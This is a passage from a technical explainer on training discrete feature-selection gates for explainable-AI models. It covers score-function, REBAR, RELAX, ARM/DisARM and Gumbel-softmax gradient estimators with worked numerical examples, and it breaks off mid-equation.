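# Training Discrete Feature-Selection Gates in Explanation Models: Bernoulli Masks, Gumbel-Softmax and ReinMax

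## What is a feature-selection gate, and why can ordinary backpropagation not train it?

Feature selection means finding the parts of an input that a prediction depends on. In explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible to people, the selection itself can serve as the explanation. For a film review that a classifier labels positive, for example, the method returns the few words that suffice for that label. The best-known explanation methods instead give every feature a real-valued score, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" in this sense. Selection is coarser than scoring because it either keeps or drops each word, and a second network makes the prediction from the kept words.

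*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach mask learning. Some mask-learning methods fit a new mask for every input. Others train one masking network. Training it takes more computation at the start, but the network can then produce a mask for any input in a single forward pass. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits the two-network design for text to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016).

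### A selector, a mask and a predictor

For the five-word review "Slow start but wonderful ending", a network called the selector reads all five words and outputs one unbounded number per word, the logit θ. The logistic function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) turns each logit into a probability p. Each word has a gate z, a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 (open, the word stays) with probability p and 0 (closed, the word is removed) otherwise. Given the review, the gates are independent of one another, and the five together form the mask.

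In code, drawing a gate means drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and opening the gate if u < p. One draw might look like this:

| | Slow | start | but | wonderful | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit θ | −1.39 | −2.20 | −0.85 | 2.20 | −0.41 |
| Opening probability p | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random number u | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Gate z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

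The second network, the predictor, receives the review with the closed words blanked out, leaving only "wonderful" here, and outputs a probability that the review is positive. If it outputs 0.9 and the review is positive, the prediction loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. This mask had a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.27, so on most passes the predictor would receive a different subset of the words.

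### The objective and the price of a gate

Write f(z) for the prediction loss under mask z. Training minimises the average loss over masks plus a charge λ for each open gate:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(z)\big] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i .$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, because a gate with probability p is open a fraction p of the time. For the review, the sum is 1.9, so the penalty at λ = 0.1 is 0.19. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) use this objective, with sentences instead of words, as the baseline they try to improve on in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*. Without some penalty, the selector can open every gate and explain nothing, as Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explainability as statistical inference*.

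λ has a plain reading: it is the drop in loss that a word must earn to stay. That puts a ceiling on the length of an explanation. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a sensible predictor with no words to go on has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so at λ = 0.1 no mask with seven or more open gates can beat the empty one.

Published values of λ are hard to compare, however, because papers scale the penalty differently. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) divides the penalty by the number of features, so the same λ penalizes each feature far less than it would with a plain count. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) writes the penalty as a plain count and reports λ = 5 for its method on images of handwritten digits. Guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a prediction loss of only ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so if each selected pixel really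 added a penalty of 5, no pixel could reduce the loss enough to offset it. The method still selected pixels along the strokes, so the code presumably averages the penalty over pixels.

λ also does not fix how much the selector keeps. Senetaire and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 100 and found that the selection rate, the average share of open gates, depended heavily on how they filled in the removed pixels. In most of their experiments they set the rate directly. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, penalize the squared gap between the number of selected words and a target, which is 10% of the text for most of their film-review models. Paranjape and colleagues pull each p towards a chosen value such as 0.1, because they found that a plain penalty per gate favored short explanations too strongly at the expense of accuracy.

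### Where the derivative disappears

Backpropagation trains a network by applying the chain rule from the loss back to each weight. For one gate the chain is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta},$$

and the middle factor breaks it. With u held at its drawn value, z is a step function of p. Raising the probability for "ending" from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing, because u is 0.58 and the gate stays closed. The derivative of z is zero everywhere except at p = u, where z jumps and has no derivative. The selector therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero from the prediction loss. The penalty λp is still an ordinary smooth function, so plain backpropagation would train the selector on the penalty alone and close every gate.

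The average loss has a useful derivative, but averaging the derivatives of individual samples doesn't give it. The step function averaged over u equals p, which has slope 1, while the average of the step function's slope over u is 0. The order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter for smooth functions, but it does for functions with a jump.

One could avoid sampling altogether and write the average out in full:

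$$\mathbb{E}_z[f(z)] = \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}^d} f(z)\prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i^{z_i}(1-p_i)^{1-z_i}.$$

Every term in the sum is differentiable in p, but there are 2^d terms, and each requires a separate run of the predictor. A five-word review takes 32 runs. At a thousand runs a second, one training step on one review would take about 17 minutes for twenty words and about 35 years for forty. Dai and Goebel work with reviews of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives around 10^77 masks. Lei and colleagues had the same sum and assumed only that they could sample masks with little computation.

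With a sampled mask, backpropagation still gives the predictor's weights a gradient that is correct on average, and it works normally from the logits back into the selector. The only part it cannot compute is the derivative of the average loss with respect to each logit. A gradient estimator is a rule for estimating that derivative from one or a few sampled masks.

### The exact gradient for one gate

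With a single gate the full sum has two terms, and the answer that an estimator should reproduce is easy to write down. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = p\,f(1) + (1-p)\,f(0).$$

Its derivative with respect to p is f(1) − f(0). Differentiating the logistic function gives dp/dθ = p(1−p), so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = p(1-p)\,\big[f(1)-f(0)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\lambda p = \lambda\,p(1-p).$$

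The penalty's contribution to the gradient can be computed exactly, without sampling. Lei and colleagues still include the penalty in the cost they use for their sampled estimate, which adds noise for no benefit when the gates are independent.

With the other four gates closed, the loss is f(1) = 0.105 when the gate for "wonderful" is open and f(0) = 0.693 when it is closed, because the predictor can then only guess. At θ = 0, where p = 0.5, the loss contributes 0.25 × (−0.588) = −0.147 to the gradient and the penalty at λ = 0.1 contributes +0.025. The total is −0.122, so gradient descent raises θ and makes the gate more likely to open. At p = 0.9 the total is still negative, because its sign depends only on whether f(0) − f(1) exceeds λ, but it has shrunk to −0.044. The factor p(1−p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and approaches 0 as p nears 0 or 1, so a nearly certain gate changes slowly, even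 if it is wrong.

With many gates, the same formula holds for each of them with an average over all the others:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}[f(z)] = p_i(1-p_i)\;\mathbb{E}_{z_{-i}}\big[f(z_i{=}1,\,z_{-i}) - f(z_i{=}0,\,z_{-i})\big].$$

Here z₋ᵢ denotes all gates except gate i. The objective is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed, so for one input and a fixed predictor, some mask of zeros and ones always attains the minimum, and the randomness serves only to help with training.

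Even the exact gradient, which averages over the states of the other gates, can lead training to a poor solution. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) test their method on data where two features matter only as a pair, and neither feature alone carries any information about the label. Suppose the pair lowers the loss by 0.3, the penalty λ for each open gate is 0.1, and both gates start at p = 0.2. Opening one gate helps only in the 20% of cases where the other is open, so it lowers the expected loss by 0.06 but adds a penalty of 0.1. Training therefore closes both gates, although opening both would lower the loss by 0.3 and add a penalty of only 0.2. A better gradient estimator would not fix this, because the exact gradient also closes the gates. Starting with a smaller λ might help. Ellinson and colleagues raise λ from near zero with the square of training time, because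 they found that a heavy early penalty traps training in poor solutions.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let G be the true gradient for a gate and g the value that an estimator returns, which changes with the sampled mask. Then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[g] - G, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[(g-\mathbb{E}[g])^2\big], \qquad \text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(g-G)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

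The mean squared error (MSE) of an estimate g is its squared bias plus its variance, because g − E[g] averages to zero, which removes the cross term. The MSE for a whole mask is the sum of the MSEs for its gates. Averaging over n independent masks divides the variance by n and does not change the bias.

Plain backpropagation is also an estimator in this sense. Its gradient estimate for the prediction loss is always 0, so it has no variance, and in the "wonderful" example at p = 0.5 its squared error is 0.147² ≈ 0.022. An unbiased estimator with a variance of 0.1 per mask would have to average five masks to beat that. But mean squared error alone is a poor guide to which estimator trains better. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of small steps, so a noisy unbiased estimator can still train the gates on the prediction loss. A bias pushes the same way at every step, and an estimate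 that is always zero never trains the gates on that loss at all. The kind of bias also matters. An estimate that is always half the true gradient still opens and closes the right gates, but more slowly, whereas training selects different features if the estimate is wrong about whether f(0) − f(1) exceeds λ.

### Soft masks, shared gates and the model under explanation

So far every mask has been hard, with entries of 0 or 1. A soft mask allows values in between, so gradients can pass through it. Ellinson and colleagues use a soft mask instead of sampled gates. Their selector outputs a value m between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the predictor receives m times the feature plus 1 − m times a random replacement value, so ordinary backpropagation reaches every weight. Multiplying a word's vector by 0.3 alone would hide very little, because the predictor can learn to scale it back up. Adding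 the random replacement makes that harder. The drawback of a soft mask is that features can be partly selected, so someone still has to decide whether a word with m = 0.3 counts as selected.

In the film-review example, the logits depend on the input, so each review gets its own mask. In global selection, the logits are free parameters and all inputs share one set of gates. *GRAFT* (2026), a model for predicting the time until an event such as death, applies the same gates to every subject in a training batch to learn which features matter across a population. *AI-Driven Discovery of Entanglement Witness in Spin Hamiltonians* (2026) trains 117 shared gates, one per type of physical input channel, keeps 32 channels, then discards the gates and trains a new classifier on those channels. Both use softened gates, as does *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025), where a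 gate is a number plus Gaussian noise, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The gradient of a shared gate averages f(1) − f(0) over the whole data set, so a feature that is decisive for only one input in a thousand will rarely have enough average benefit to outweigh λ.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) distinguishes explanations made after the fact from models trained from the start to give a rationale, a subset of the text that supports the prediction. Training the selector and predictor together on true labels produces the second kind. Dai and Goebel describe this joint training as a chicken-and-egg problem because the selector needs a good predictor to learn which words help, and the predictor needs good selections to become good. In the formula, this means f changes while the gates train.

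To explain an existing classifier, one can instead freeze it and train only the selector. But a classifier trained on whole reviews was never trained on a review with four words missing, and Jethani and colleagues object that its output on such inputs means little. A common workaround is to train a new predictor, called a surrogate, to imitate the original classifier on masked inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that L2X, a method by Chen and colleagues, does this implicitly. The mask then shows which features the surrogate needs to reproduce the original's outputs, and these may differ from the features the original used.

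### The founding models as one likelihood

Senetaire and colleagues put these variations into one formula, which they call LEX, for "latent variable as explanation". The mask is a hidden variable, and the model's prediction is an average over masks. Training maximises, summed over the training examples,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p(\tilde x\mid x,z)}\big[q(y\mid \tilde x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[R(z)\big].$$

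A model in this family has four replaceable parts: the predictor q, the selector p(z|x), an imputation rule that turns the input x and the mask into a filled-in input x̃, and a regulariser R that keeps the mask small. Four founding models fit this scheme. Lei and colleagues penalise each selected word and also each switch between selected and unselected neighbours. The second penalty favours whole phrases. They also tried a selector in which each choice depends on earlier ones, but it gained little. On beer reviews, 96.3% of its selected words fell in sentences that annotators had marked as describing the beer's appearance, compared with 94.8% for independent gates at nearly the same selection rate.

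L2X fixes the number of selected features in advance. INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, lets the number vary from input to input and adds a third network, a baseline, to stabilize the selector's training. REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, keeps INVASE's independent gates but trains the predictor on masks drawn by coin flips, so that the selector cannot pass the label to the predictor through its choice of features.

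| Model | Mask distribution | Regularisation | Imputation | Training regime | Gradient estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale extraction, Lei and colleagues | Bernoulli gates | Count of open gates, plus continuity | Word removed, or padding value | Selector and predictor together, on true labels | Score-function (REINFORCE) |
| L2X, Chen and colleagues | Subset of limited size | Built into the distribution | Zeros | Surrogate of a given model | Gumbel-softmax relaxation |
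| INVASE, Yoon and colleagues | Independent Bernoulli gates | Count of open gates | Zeros | Surrogate of a given model | Score-function with a baseline network |
| REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues | Independent Bernoulli gates | Count of open gates | Zeros, with a predictor trained on random masks | Selector against a separately trained predictor | REBAR, a score-function estimator with a relaxation-based correction |

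The training regimes are more flexible than they appear in the table. Jethani and colleagues note that the labels can come from either the data or a trained model without changing the form of the objective.

The founding models also differ from LEX in that they average the logarithm of the prediction over masks, as J does, whereas LEX takes the logarithm of the average. By Jensen's inequality, they therefore maximise a lower bound on the LEX likelihood. For "wonderful" at p = 0.5, the correct label has probability 0.9 under one mask and 0.5 under the other. The average loss is 0.399, while the loss of the average prediction is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357. Senetaire and colleagues narrow this gap by averaging ten sampled masks inside the logarithm. The gradients also differ. At p = 0.9, the prediction term contributes −0.053 under the averaged loss and −0.042 under the likelihood. At that point, a word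 worth up to 0.588 under the averaged loss is worth only 0.465 under the likelihood, so the same λ can keep a word under one objective and drop it under the other.

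## How well do unbiased gradient estimates work for gates?

The oldest unbiased gradient estimator for a gate is REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator or the likelihood-ratio estimator. It needs one sampled mask and no derivative of the loss with respect to that mask. Dong, Mnih and Tucker (2020) note in *DisARM* that nearly every later unbiased estimator for discrete variables is a less noisy variant of REINFORCE.

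### The score-function estimator

A gate takes the value z with probability p^z (1−p)^(1−z). Since dp/dθ = p(1−p), the logarithm of that probability has a very simple derivative:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big[z\ln p+(1-z)\ln(1-p)\big]=z(1-p)-(1-z)p=z-p .$$

The estimator multiplies this derivative by the loss:

$$g=f(z)\,(z-p).$$

If the gate came out open, z − p is positive and gradient descent lowers θ. If it came out closed, gradient descent raises θ. Every draw therefore pushes against whatever the gate has just done, and it pushes harder when the loss is high. The state with the lower loss wins only on average. That average is

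$$\mathbb{E}[g]=p\,f(1)(1-p)+(1-p)\,f(0)(-p)=p(1-p)\big[f(1)-f(0)\big],$$

which is the exact gradient, so the bias is zero.

With d gates, the log-probability of the mask is a sum over gates, so the estimate for gate i is f(z)(zᵢ − pᵢ). The same calculation holds for any fixed setting of the other gates, so it holds on average over them. One run of the predictor gives an estimate for every gate.

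### What a constant does to the noise

Suppose training has made the predictor more confident, and it now gives the correct label a probability of 0.9975 when it sees "wonderful". Then f(1) = 0.0025, while f(0) is still 0.693. The first row below shows the estimate's two equally likely values at p = 0.5. The other rows use the same loss with a constant added or subtracted.

| Loss in the estimate | Value if open | Value if closed | Mean | Standard deviation |
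|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.001 | −0.347 | −0.173 | 0.174 |
| f + 10 | 5.001 | −5.347 | −0.173 | 5.174 |
| f − 0.34775 | −0.173 | −0.173 | −0.173 | 0 |

Adding a constant c to the loss adds c(z − p) to the estimate. Since z − p averages to zero, the estimate's mean doesn't change, but its noise can grow thirtyfold or vanish. A number b subtracted from the loss to reduce this noise is called a baseline. It may depend on the input and the other gates, but not on the gate whose gradient it helps to estimate.

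For one gate with baseline b, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)) · |(1−p)f(1) + p f(0) − b|, so the best baseline is (1−p)f(1) + p f(0). The average loss swaps these weights, giving p f(1) + (1−p)f(0). The two are equal at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.1 the average loss is 0.624 and the best baseline is 0.072. Subtracting the average loss at p = 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 0.166, from 0.021 with no baseline. The difference matters less with many gates, since one gate rarely changes the loss by much.

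### Why more gates mean more noise

With a single gate, a perfect constant removes all the noise only because nothing else affects the loss. In a full mask, each gate's estimate uses the whole loss, most of which is due to the other gates.

If the loss depends only on "wonderful", whose gate has p = 0.5, then the true gradient for the "Slow" gate, which has p = 0.2, is zero. Its estimate, f(z)(z − 0.2), has a standard deviation of 0.196, which is larger than the true gradient for "wonderful". The best constant baseline reduces this to 0.138. It can't remove the remaining noise because the loss still changes whenever the gate for "wonderful" does.

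A simple case gives the rate of growth. Let all d gates have p = 0.5, and let each one change the loss by the same amount a, independently of the others. The true gradient for each gate then has size a/4. With the best constant baseline, the standard deviation of its estimate is

$$\frac{a}{4}\sqrt{d-1}.$$

The noise-to-signal ratio is √(d−1) for any a. For a 256-token review, the ratio is about 16, so we would have to average over 255 masks to reduce the noise on one gate to the size of its gradient. Real losses are not additive, but the mechanism is the same.

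This noise still averages out over many reviews, but it slows training, because the variance determines the largest learning rate that keeps training stable, as Dong, Mnih and Tucker point out in *Coupled Gradient Estimators for Discrete Latent Variables* (2021). *Gradient Estimation for Binary Latent Variables via Gradient Variance Clipping* (2022) repeats the common view that the plain estimator applies almost everywhere but is in many cases too noisy to be useful on its own.

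### Baselines in practice

INVASE's baseline comes from a network that predicts the label from the full input. In Jethani and colleagues' formulation, the selector's training signal is the predictor's loss on the masked input minus this network's loss on the full input. The subtraction helps with inputs that are hard to predict even without masking. If an ambiguous review has a loss of 2 when the network is given the full text, the baseline removes most of that 2 from every gate's estimate.

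The baseline does little for easy inputs. In the "wonderful" example, the full review has a loss of about 0.0025, and subtracting it lowers the standard deviation by less than 1%. This may be why, as Senetaire and colleagues report, the INVASE team conceded during peer review that the baseline had not improved their results.

A second mask provides a baseline without another network. Draw two independent masks z and z′ for the same input, and let the loss of each serve as the baseline for the other. The average of the two estimates simplifies to

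$$g_i=\tfrac12\big[f(z)-f(z')\big]\,(z_i-z'_i).$$

This is the leave-one-out estimator. With more than two masks, each mask's baseline is the average loss of the others. Any constant added to the loss cancels, and a gate with the same value in both masks gets an estimate of zero. Averaging two plain estimates can be a better use of two predictor runs. For the single gate above, the average has a standard deviation of 0.123, compared with 0.173 for leave-one-out, because f(1) happens to be almost zero. If the loss were higher by 10, the standard deviation would still be 0.173 for leave-one-out but would rise to 3.7 for the average.

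### Control variates and REBAR

A baseline is the simplest kind of control variate. In general, a control variate is a random quantity c that varies along with the estimate g and has an average that one can compute. The corrected estimate is

$$g-\eta\,\big(c-\mathbb{E}[c]\big),$$

which has the same mean as g for any scale η. The best scale is Cov(g, c)/Var(c), and it leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between g and c. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%. For a baseline, c is z − p and η is b.

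A constant cannot follow the loss from one mask to the next. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, built a control variate that does, using a softened copy of the same mask. The construction starts by writing the gate as a threshold on a continuous number:

$$h=\theta+\ln\frac{u}{1-u},\qquad z=1 \text{ if } h>0,\qquad s=\sigma(h/\tau).$$

When u is uniform between 0 and 1, h is positive with probability p, so z is the usual gate. The soft gate s is the two-valued case of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, and it is close to z when the temperature τ is low. Backpropagation can differentiate f(s) with respect to θ.

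One can estimate the gradient of the average of f(s) with the score function of h, which is noisy, or by backpropagating through s, which is usually much less noisy. The difference between the two estimates averages to zero, so it is a valid control variate. Tucker and colleagues found that it reduced the variance but did not beat existing methods. The control variate adds noise of its own because the score function of h changes with the exact value of h, whereas the factor z − p in the original estimate depends only on whether the gate is open.

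Their remedy is to draw a second continuous number, h̃, after the gate's state has come out. It follows the distribution of h given that state. With v uniform between 0 and 1,

$$\tilde h=\begin{cases}\ \ \ln\!\Big(\dfrac{v}{1-v}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-p}+1\Big) & \text{if } z=1,\\[2ex] -\ln\!\Big(\dfrac{v}{1-v}\cdot\dfrac{1}{p}+1\Big) & \text{if } z=0,\end{cases}\qquad \tilde s=\sigma(\tilde h/\tau).$$

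The new control variate is f(s̃)(z − p). It has the same factor z − p as the estimate it corrects, so the two can be highly correlated.

What remains is to find its average. Drawing z and then h̃ gives the same distribution as drawing h directly, so f(s̃) and f(s) have the same average and that average has one gradient. Along the two-stage route, θ acts in two places. It changes how likely each state of the gate is, which contributes E[f(s̃)(z − p)], and it shifts h̃ within a given state, which contributes E[∂f(s̃)/∂θ]. The direct route gives E[∂f(s)/∂θ]. Setting the two routes equal yields

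$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde s)(z-p)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial f(\tilde s)}{\partial\theta}\Big],$$

and backpropagation supplies both terms on the right. The REBAR estimator is therefore

$$g=\big[f(z)-\eta f(\tilde s)\big](z-p)+\eta\Big[\frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial\theta}-\frac{\partial f(\tilde s)}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

As written, this takes three runs of the predictor, on z, s and s̃. Tucker and colleagues avoid one of these runs by choosing v so that h̃ equals h. At p = 0.5, for example, u = 0.7 and v = 0.4 both give 0.85. One soft run then gives the value for both terms, but their derivatives still differ. In this example, a small increase in θ raises h by the same amount but raises h̃ by only 0.29 times that amount.

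The estimator is unbiased for every η and every τ, so both can adapt during training to keep the variance low, and nobody has to choose a temperature in advance.

REBAR needs a predictor that accepts half-open gates. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, object that a loss meant for discrete inputs has essentially undefined behavior between them. Suppose the predictor's logit for "positive" is 5.99 times the gate for "wonderful", which reproduces the losses of 0.693 with the gate closed and 0.0025 with it open. At a half-open gate the loss is 0.049, much nearer the open value than the closed one. Such a mismatch doesn't change the mean of the gradient estimate, but it weakens the correlation that REBAR relies on to reduce noise.

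RELAX, Grathwohl and colleagues' estimator, replaces f(s) and f(s̃) in the formula with a small neural network, so the predictor itself can be a black box. It trains the network to make the estimate g less noisy. Since the mean of g is fixed, lowering the average of g² lowers the variance, and the gradient of g² with respect to the network's weights is easy to compute. In their experiments with discrete generative models, however, Grathwohl and colleagues kept the relaxed loss and added a learned correction to it. Dong and colleagues argue that RELAX's strong results depend on that relaxation.

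### Paired masks: ARM and DisARM

Yin and Zhou (2018), in *ARM*, avoid soft masks altogether. Their estimator uses each random number u twice, once as u and once as 1 − u, which gives two hard masks that tend to disagree:

$$z_i=1 \text{ if } u_i<p_i,\qquad \tilde z_i=1 \text{ if } u_i>1-p_i,\qquad g_i=\big[f(\tilde z)-f(z)\big]\,(u_i-\tfrac12).$$

The random numbers drawn earlier for the five-word review (0.64, 0.35, 0.81, 0.27 and 0.58) opened only the gate for "wonderful". Their mirror images open the gates for "but" and "wonderful". Suppose the loss is 0.105 for the first mask and 0.085 for the second. The masks differ only in the gate for "but", so only that gate can have caused the change in loss. But ARM gives all five gates a non-zero estimate. The gate for "wonderful" gets −0.020 × (0.27 − 0.5) = +0.0046, a small push towards closing, even though it was open in both masks.

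Yin and Zhou prove that, for one gate and a loss that never changes sign, ARM's worst-case variance is at most 16/25 of the plain estimator's. This bound doesn't show that ARM is better for the same compute, because ARM runs the predictor twice, and averaging two plain estimates would halve the variance. ARM helps most when the loss contains a large constant, which cancels when ARM subtracts one run's loss from the other's.

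DisARM removes the stray pushes. Dong and colleagues replace uᵢ with its average value given the two masks, which keeps the mean and can only lower the variance. The result is

$$g_i=\tfrac12\big[f(z)-f(\tilde z)\big]\,(z_i-\tilde z_i)\,\max(p_i,1-p_i).$$

In the example, "but" gets ½ × 0.020 × (−1) × 0.7 = −0.007 and the other four gates get zero. Yin and four other researchers independently found the same estimator and called it U2G.

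Apart from the last factor, this is the leave-one-out formula. Dong and colleagues (2021) explain the factor as a correction for how often the two samples disagree. Two independent draws of a gate disagree with probability 2p(1−p), while a mirrored pair disagrees more often, with probability 2·min(p, 1−p). Dividing the first probability by the second gives max(p, 1−p), and multiplying by this factor corrects for the extra disagreements. The same correction works for other ways of linking two samples, and Dong and colleagues use it for variables with more than two values, such as a choice of one segment out of 64. Their method still needs only two evaluations, whereas the number needed by one earlier extension of ARM to such variables can grow with the square of the number of options.

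Noise still grows with the number of gates when masks are paired. In the additive example at p = 0.5, DisARM has exactly the variance of a one-mask estimate with the best constant baseline, so the ratio of noise to signal is still √(d−1). DisARM does not require a search for that baseline, however. For some losses, mirrored pairs can be noisier than independent pairs, and Dong and colleagues (2020) describe a mixture of the two whose proportions adapt during training.

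### Cost and benchmark results

| Estimator | Predictor runs per estimate | Runs the predictor on soft masks | Needs the predictor's derivative in the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum over masks | 2^d | No | No |
| Score function | 1 | No | No |
| Score function with a baseline network | 1, plus 1 of the baseline network | No | No |
| Leave-one-out, n masks | n | No | No |
| ARM, DisARM, coupled estimators | 2 | No | No |
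| REBAR | 2 (3 without shared noise) | Yes | Yes |
| RELAX with a learned network only | 1, plus runs of the learned network | No | No |

Most evidence on how these estimators compare comes from generative models that encode an image in a few hundred on/off variables and reconstruct it. The score is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the images, and higher is better. On handwritten digits with a nonlinear model of 200 variables, Tucker and colleagues report −101.1 for REBAR and −102.2 for a score-function estimator with a learned baseline. The gap was larger for filling in the bottom half of a digit, where REBAR scored −46.4 and the score-function estimator −54.1. These comparisons count training steps, and each REBAR step takes twice the computation.

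Dong and colleagues included the simple leave-one-out estimator in their comparison, which earlier papers had not done. On a similar digit task it scored −102.45, about the same as DisARM (−102.56) and RELAX (−102.53) and well ahead of ARM (−107.32). On linear models, DisARM consistently beat leave-one-out and RELAX did better still, but training with RELAX took nearly twice as long. In the 2021 experiments, on variables with 64 values each, RELAX had the best score on all three data sets.

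These results suggest that sampling two masks and subtracting one loss from the other gives most of the benefit when training gates. They may not fully carry over to feature selection, because many variables matter at once in these models, whereas a selector has to find a few useful features among many useless ones.

### Where explanation models use this route

REAL-X trains its selector with REBAR, which also runs the predictor on soft masks. The predictor learns only from hard masks, so its predictions on soft ones may be odd. REBAR uses those predictions only in a correction that averages to zero, so they can add noise to the gradient estimate but not bias.

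That guarantee is easy to lose. Senetaire and colleagues fill in removed pixels with random draws from a model of the data, which requires each pixel to be either fully kept or fully removed. They therefore harden the soft mask inside REBAR and use a substitute for its derivative. Because the substitute is not the true derivative of the hardened loss, the two sides of REBAR's correction may no longer match, and the estimate can be biased.

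The methods that run the predictor only on hard masks avoid the problem. They also work when no derivative with respect to the mask is available, such as when removing a word shortens the text, the loss comes from a lookup table, or the classifier's interface returns only probabilities. Hard masks can also save computation if the predictor skips whatever the mask removes.

FEX, introduced in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025), uses this freedom to explain a frozen classifier that it can only query. A selector outputs the probability of keeping each image patch or word, and these probabilities are the explanation. For each input, FEX samples several masks and rewards each one with the classifier's probability for the class divided by the number of features kept. A second network predicts the average reward for the input, which serves as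 the baseline.

Up to this point, FEX closely resembles INVASE with the predictor held fixed. FEX adds the clipping rule from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to limit how far one update can change the probability of a mask. Clipping sets some gradients to zero, which makes training more stable but means the gradient estimates are no longer strictly unbiased. FEX also adds a term that ties the average score for each class to the classifier's probability for that class. Without this term, the selector could not distinguish the evidence for "golden retriever" from the evidence for "Siamese cat" in the same photograph.

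The reward takes the place of the penalty λ and penalizes extra patches heavily. One patch that gives the class a probability of 0.6 has a reward of 0.6, while two patches that raise it to 0.99 have a reward of only 0.495. Pan and colleagues want the opening probabilities to approximate a distribution in which each mask's probability is proportional to its reward. But maximizing the average reward concentrates the selector on the single best mask, and the term that should keep it spread out has a weight of only 0.00001. Presumably the single epoch of training ends long before the selector concentrates on one mask.

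On ImageNet photographs, Pan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches first and measured how fast the classifier's accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.322 for FEX and 0.365 for the best competing method, which uses the classifier's internals (lower is better). Sampling five masks per image instead of one improved FEX's figure from 0.338 to 0.322, and sampling ten did not improve it further.

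The reported savings of over 97% in time and 70% in memory are for using the trained selector and exclude training. FEX took 7.0 seconds and 2.0 gigabytes to explain 1,000 predictions of an image classifier, while three methods that query the classifier many times for each image took between 260 and 313 seconds and between 7.1 and 24.5 gigabytes. These savings come from having a trained selector, not from the gradient estimator, since FastSHAP, which also trains a network to explain in one pass but without policy gradients, took 11.6 seconds and 1.2 gigabytes. Training FEX on 1.3 million images took about five hours on one A100 graphics processor, so its total time, including training, drops below that of the fastest query-based method after roughly 71,000 explanations.

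## What changes when Gumbel-softmax makes a gate continuous?

A score-function estimator uses only the loss of the whole mask. When the predictor is a neural network, backpropagation can also compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each gate. Hard gates can't change by small amounts, so Gumbel-softmax replaces them with soft gates during training, which lets gradients flow from the loss through the mask into the selector. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) introduced the construction independently.

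### From the Gumbel-max trick to a soft gate

Suppose a selector must pick one of three words, with probability 0.7 for "wonderful", 0.2 for "ending" and 0.1 for "Slow". The Gumbel-max trick draws a uniform random number u for each word, turns it into Gumbel noise g = −ln(−ln u), and picks the word with the largest value of ln π + g, where π is the word's probability.

The trick works because −ln u is an exponential random waiting time with an average of 1. The sum ln π + g equals −ln(waiting time/π), so the word with the largest sum is the one with the shortest waiting time after division by π. Dividing by π gives each word a waiting time with rate π, and the probability that a given word's time is the shortest is its share of the total rate.

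With u = 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the three sums are −0.54, −0.11 and −1.94, so this draw picks "ending". Every step up to the sums has a derivative with respect to the probabilities. Only picking the largest does not, and the relaxation replaces that step with a softmax at temperature τ:

$$y_k=\frac{\exp\big((\ln\pi_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

For the same draw, the three words get weights of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09 at τ = 1, and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00 at τ = 0.1.

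A gate is a choice between two options, open and closed, so only the difference between two Gumbel numbers matters. That difference has a logistic distribution, which a single uniform number can produce as ln u − ln(1−u). The soft gate is therefore

$$\tilde z=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta+\ln u-\ln(1-u)}{\tau}\right),$$

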